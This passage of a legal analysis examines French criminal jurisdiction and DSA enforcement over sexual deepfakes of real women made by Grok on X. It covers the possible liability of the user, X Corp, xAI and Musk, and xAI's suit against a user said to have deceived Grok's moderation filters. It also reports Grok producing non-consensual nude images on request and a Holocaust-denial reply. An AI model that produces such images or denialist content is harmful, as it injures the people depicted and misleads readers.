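X Corp and xAI are American companies, and the servers that made an image may be anywhere. Article 113-2-1 of the Penal Code, which Parliament added in 2016, largely solves the jurisdiction problem this creates. An offence committed through an electronic communications network counts as committed in France if the victim is an individual living there or an organisation based there. The person pictured doesn't have to be French, and the offender can be abroad.

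For offences without an identified victim in France, prosecutors can use the older rule in Article 113-2, which applies when any element of an offence takes place in France. Downloading an abuse image in Lyon meets that test wherever the child lives. Grok's denial of the gas chambers was in French and appeared under a French Holocaust denier's post, so prosecutors could argue that it was aimed at a French audience. French courts have been less willing to hear cases about foreign-language publications merely because people in France could open them.

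French courts with jurisdiction over the user's offence can also try an accomplice who helped from abroad. X can complain that evidence and executives are in the United States, but it would struggle to argue that French courts lack jurisdiction over an image of a woman living in France.

### One image and four possible defendants

Suppose a woman living in Lyon posts a photo of herself in a winter coat on 30 December 2025. A man she has never met replies by tagging Grok and asking it to take off her clothes. Grok's account posts a realistic picture of her naked. She has not consented, and nobody at X or xAI has seen the picture or received a complaint about this use of Grok. The image is clearly sexual, so the separate argument about bikinis does not arise.

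**The user** who asked for the image is the easiest person to prosecute. The deepfake offence covers making such an image public "by any means", so a court could find that he published it, using Grok as his tool. His request is good evidence of intent, and because he made it in a public thread, he would struggle to claim that he expected a private answer. His lawyer would probably point out that he did not post the image himself.

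Prosecutors could instead treat the user who prompted Grok as an accomplice who gave instructions, but that requires a main offence by someone else. If nobody at X or xAI intended to publish the image, there may be no such offence, and the user could not be an accomplice. The user may also be hard to find if the account is anonymous, since investigators would depend on X for an email or IP address.

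French press law sometimes treats the publisher as the main offender, even when someone else had the idea. The Ministère de la Justice (2026) cites a 1963 ruling about a journalist who invented a story that French bombers had used a base in Morocco during the Algerian war. The court convicted the director of the publication as the main offender and the journalist as his accomplice. The case offers a parallel for X, although the press rules probably don't govern deepfakes on the platform.

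**X Corp** could more easily deny that anyone there meant to publish the image than deny that it was published, since it appeared on X's network through an account integrated into its product. But Article 121-2 requires prosecutors to find an organ or representative who committed the offence on X's behalf. They would look for whoever approved Grok's public image replies and examine what that person knew. A test report showing that Grok readily undressed women would be very strong evidence, much stronger than a general warning that people misuse image generators.

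French law does not normally treat taking a risk as intent. Someone who releases a product while realising that a few people may abuse it is at most reckless. In this example, intent is the weakest part of the case against X Corp.

As with the data offences, X Corp could also argue that the group's Irish company was responsible. Prosecutors would need contracts, technical records or emails showing that X Corp controlled the relevant function.

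**xAI** made the software that produced the image. If it also ran Grok's account, prosecutors could treat it as the publisher. If X Corp ran the account, they could argue instead that xAI knowingly supplied the means for the offence. Releasing the image-editing function was a positive act, so xAI couldn't claim that it had only failed to act. Prosecutors would find it hard to prove that a representative of xAI knew enough about the likely offences.

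xAI is more closely connected to the images than X Corp is, because it trained Grok and could filter requests and results. That is evidence that xAI had control over Grok, but the offence requires intent. To prove intent, prosecutors would want the instructions xAI gave Grok, the results of its safety tests, and any decision to remove or weaken a filter. Much of that evidence is probably in the United States, whose Justice Department has refused to help.

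**Musk** is the hardest to convict in this example. Prosecutors would have to prove that he personally approved the function knowing it would undress real people without their consent, or knowingly helped in some other way. It isn't enough that he controls both companies and is known for involving himself in their products. His joke on 31 December about a picture of himself in a bikini could not have helped anyone make the Lyon image, because that image was made the day before.

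Even for later images, Musk's posts would be weak evidence of incitement. Article 121-7 requires a gift, a threat, an order or one of the other means it lists, and a row of emojis is not among them. It would be much stronger evidence than anything he has written in public if a colleague had emailed him a warning about undressed women and he had replied that the filters should stay off.

### The same image after a warning

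Now suppose the man makes his request on 6 January 2026, when Grok still undresses people in images if users ask. By then French ministers have publicly reported sexual images made by Grok to the prosecutor, newspapers around the world have covered them, and Musk has written in response that users who make illegal content will face consequences.

The case against the user is unchanged, but the case against the companies is much stronger because their managers now know that the function is producing these images in large numbers and will produce more if they leave it on. The Cour de cassation has held since 1994 that someone who knowingly breaks a legal rule shows criminal intent. Prosecutors could argue that each further day the companies left the function on, they decided to continue publishing the images.

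X and xAI would reply that being warned about a function doesn't mean they knew about the picture of the woman in Lyon. This would be a good answer for an image that a user uploaded, since a host can't remove something it hasn't found. It is less convincing for Grok, because instead of searching through other people's posts, the companies could switch off image editing until they had fixed it.

They might also describe leaving the feature on as an omission. That argument became weaker on 8 or 9 January, when X restricted image generation through Grok's account to paying subscribers, because somebody had considered the feature and decided to keep it for them. If investigators can identify who made that decision and what they had read about the images beforehand, they will have something close to the positive act that complicity requires. Both companies may be most exposed for the period between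 this change and the announcement of stricter limits on 14 January.

The warning is better evidence that Musk knew about the images than that he was personally involved. His post of 3 January makes it hard to argue that he hadn't heard of them. Prosecutors would still need to show that he decided to leave the function on, or that others brought the decision to him and he let it stand. A criminal court can't convict him by assuming that somebody consulted him about a worldwide scandal involving his own product, though it would be surprising if nobody had.

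The warning strengthens the case only for images that appeared after it, so it can't establish intent for the picture Grok posted earlier, on 30 December. Judges will therefore need to determine when each picture appeared and when each manager learned of the problem.

### xAI's lawsuit against a user

Musk and his companies have consistently said that the people who write the requests are responsible. Gulf News' *Musk says users, not Grok, are liable* also quotes a company promise to ban offenders permanently and cooperate with law enforcement. The promise to cooperate is hard to reconcile with French investigators' complaints about X's cooperation, but the basic argument is reasonable, because the man in the example chose the victim, made the request and knew that she had not agreed.

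xAI took this argument to court on 14 July 2026, when it sued one of its own users for the first time. Clubic's *Un utilisateur génère des contenus illégaux avec Grok, xAI l'attaque en justice* (2026) reports that it filed a 12-page complaint in a federal court in Texas against Terry Harwood, a South Carolina man already facing charges of sexually exploiting minors. According to xAI, Harwood opened several accounts under false identities and wrote requests designed to deceive Grok's moderation systems. He allegedly used them to turn ordinary photos into explicit images.

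*xAI d'Elon Musk, ne pouvant plus nier que Grok génère du contenu*, published by Developpez.com, interprets the lawsuit as an attempt to present xAI as the supplier of a neutral tool before victims sue it. That motive is plausible, and it is compatible with a company's obvious interest in stopping someone who uses its product to abuse children.

If xAI's account of Harwood is accurate, it is a good defence for those particular images. A company has not knowingly helped a user who lies and experiments until he gets past its filter, and a French court might well agree on similar facts. But most of the people who used Grok to undress women in images on X in January needed only a few plain words, and xAI's emphasis on Harwood's effort draws attention to how easy it was for them.

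xAI can't sue Harwood for making illegal images with Grok without also admitting that Grok made them. This admission makes it harder to dismiss the danger as hypothetical in any later case, although it doesn't prove intent and an American civil claim would not bind French judges. After July 2026, xAI would need to explain what it had done to stop others from using the same method.

xAI's own rules offer it some help. Its acceptable use policy already prohibited pornographic depictions of real people before the scandal, and its managers can cite that as evidence that they didn't want such images. Prosecutors would answer that the ban also shows xAI had foreseen them. Much depends on whether anyone tried to enforce the ban through Grok's filters or left it as a sentence in the terms.

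The restrictions that X introduced in January reduced the number of sexualised images, which makes it hard to argue that the company was set on publishing them. But they do not undo an offence already committed. A court would be more likely to consider them when choosing a sentence, or when deciding whether managers had acted as soon as they understood the problem.

Lack of intent remains the best defence for all three companies and for Musk. On the evidence public so far, it would probably defeat a prosecution over the first images in December, but it looks much weaker for images Grok posted after the first week of January.

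### The European Commission's investigation of Grok

The European Commission is separately examining many of the same events under the Digital Services Act (DSA). In January 2026 it began investigating whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service in the EU, according to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). It also extended its earlier inquiry into how X recommends posts. The relevant duties, which apply to the largest platforms, are in Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA, as Bellissens notes.

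No decision in the Grok investigation appears to have become public by early December 2026. On 3 December, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) still described it as a "critical stress test" for the law. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs more rules on AI or should enforce those it has, which is a fair question almost a year after the images appeared. Her statement that Grok produced "at least" 23,000 child sexual abuse images is too strong, because the CCDH estimated the number of sexualised images, which were not necessarily illegal.

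An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect the same week, but it can't apply to images from the previous winter.

The Commission has the easier task, because a platform can breach Article 35 by failing to take reasonable measures against a risk. The Commission doesn't have to identify a victim, a guilty manager or criminal intent. It can fine X up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover and order it to change its service. But it can't convict anyone or punish Musk personally for a sexual deepfake, whereas a French criminal court can do both if it has the evidence.

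#### Can both cases continue?

X, xAI and Musk can in principle be criminally liable for what Grok produced. The DSA leaves it largely to national law to define which content is illegal, and it doesn't take criminal cases away from national courts. Only the Commission may enforce Articles 34 and 35 against X, so a French judge could not fine the company for a poor risk assessment as such, but could still decide whether somebody intentionally published an illegal image.

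Under Article 82 of the DSA, a French court may not contradict a Commission decision on the same matter, and should avoid conflicting with one that the Commission is preparing. It can pause its own case if necessary. A conflict is most likely over the illicit-platform offence, which can depend on a breach of the DSA. It is much less likely over the deepfakes, because a Commission finding that X had taken reasonable precautions overall would not settle whether a manager had knowingly allowed a particular offence.

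X could also object that it would be punished twice. EU law prohibits criminally punishing the same person twice for the same facts, and a large regulatory fine can count as criminal punishment. But in *bpost* (2022), the Court of Justice allowed two sets of proceedings where the law makes them foreseeable, the authorities coordinate and the total penalty is proportionate. Failing to assess risks before launching Grok is also different conduct from publishing a particular image. Musk could not rely on a fine against X, because he is a separate legal person.

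Another possible objection is that X has its European headquarters in Ireland, and EU countries must generally leave the regulation of an online service to the country where it is based. But this principle has exceptions, and the directive behind it specifically allows for criminal investigations. Lausson (2026) reports in *Pornhub, Xvideos, xHamster : la justice valide la méthode de la France* that on 16 June 2026 the Court of Justice allowed France to impose its age checks on pornographic sites based elsewhere, subject to conditions. X Corp and xAI are also American companies, so they would have difficulty claiming a protection meant for services established in the EU.

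The American government opposes European supervision of X as well as the French prosecution. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Justice Department asked to support X in its court challenge to the separate €120 million DSA fine. A Commission spokesman replied that the Commission was enforcing the law "objectively, transparently and with a solid case". Because Washington is also resisting a regulatory fine, its refusal to help France is harder to attribute solely to the use of criminal law.

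Each of the two European investigations could produce evidence useful to the other. The DSA requires very large platforms to assess risks before launching any function likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The Commission is checking whether X did this for Grok. If X recorded that users might digitally undress real women, and released the function without adequate filters, that record would be valuable evidence of what its managers knew. If X made no assessment, that would help the Commission prove a breach but would give French judges little evidence of intent.

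French judges could ask the Commission for such a document without going through the United States. In *Zwartveld* (1990), a Dutch investigating judge wanted Commission inspection reports for a fish-trade fraud case. The Court of Justice ruled that the Commission had to cooperate unless it had compelling reasons to refuse. The Commission might want to protect its own investigation or X's business secrets, but it would have to justify withholding the document.
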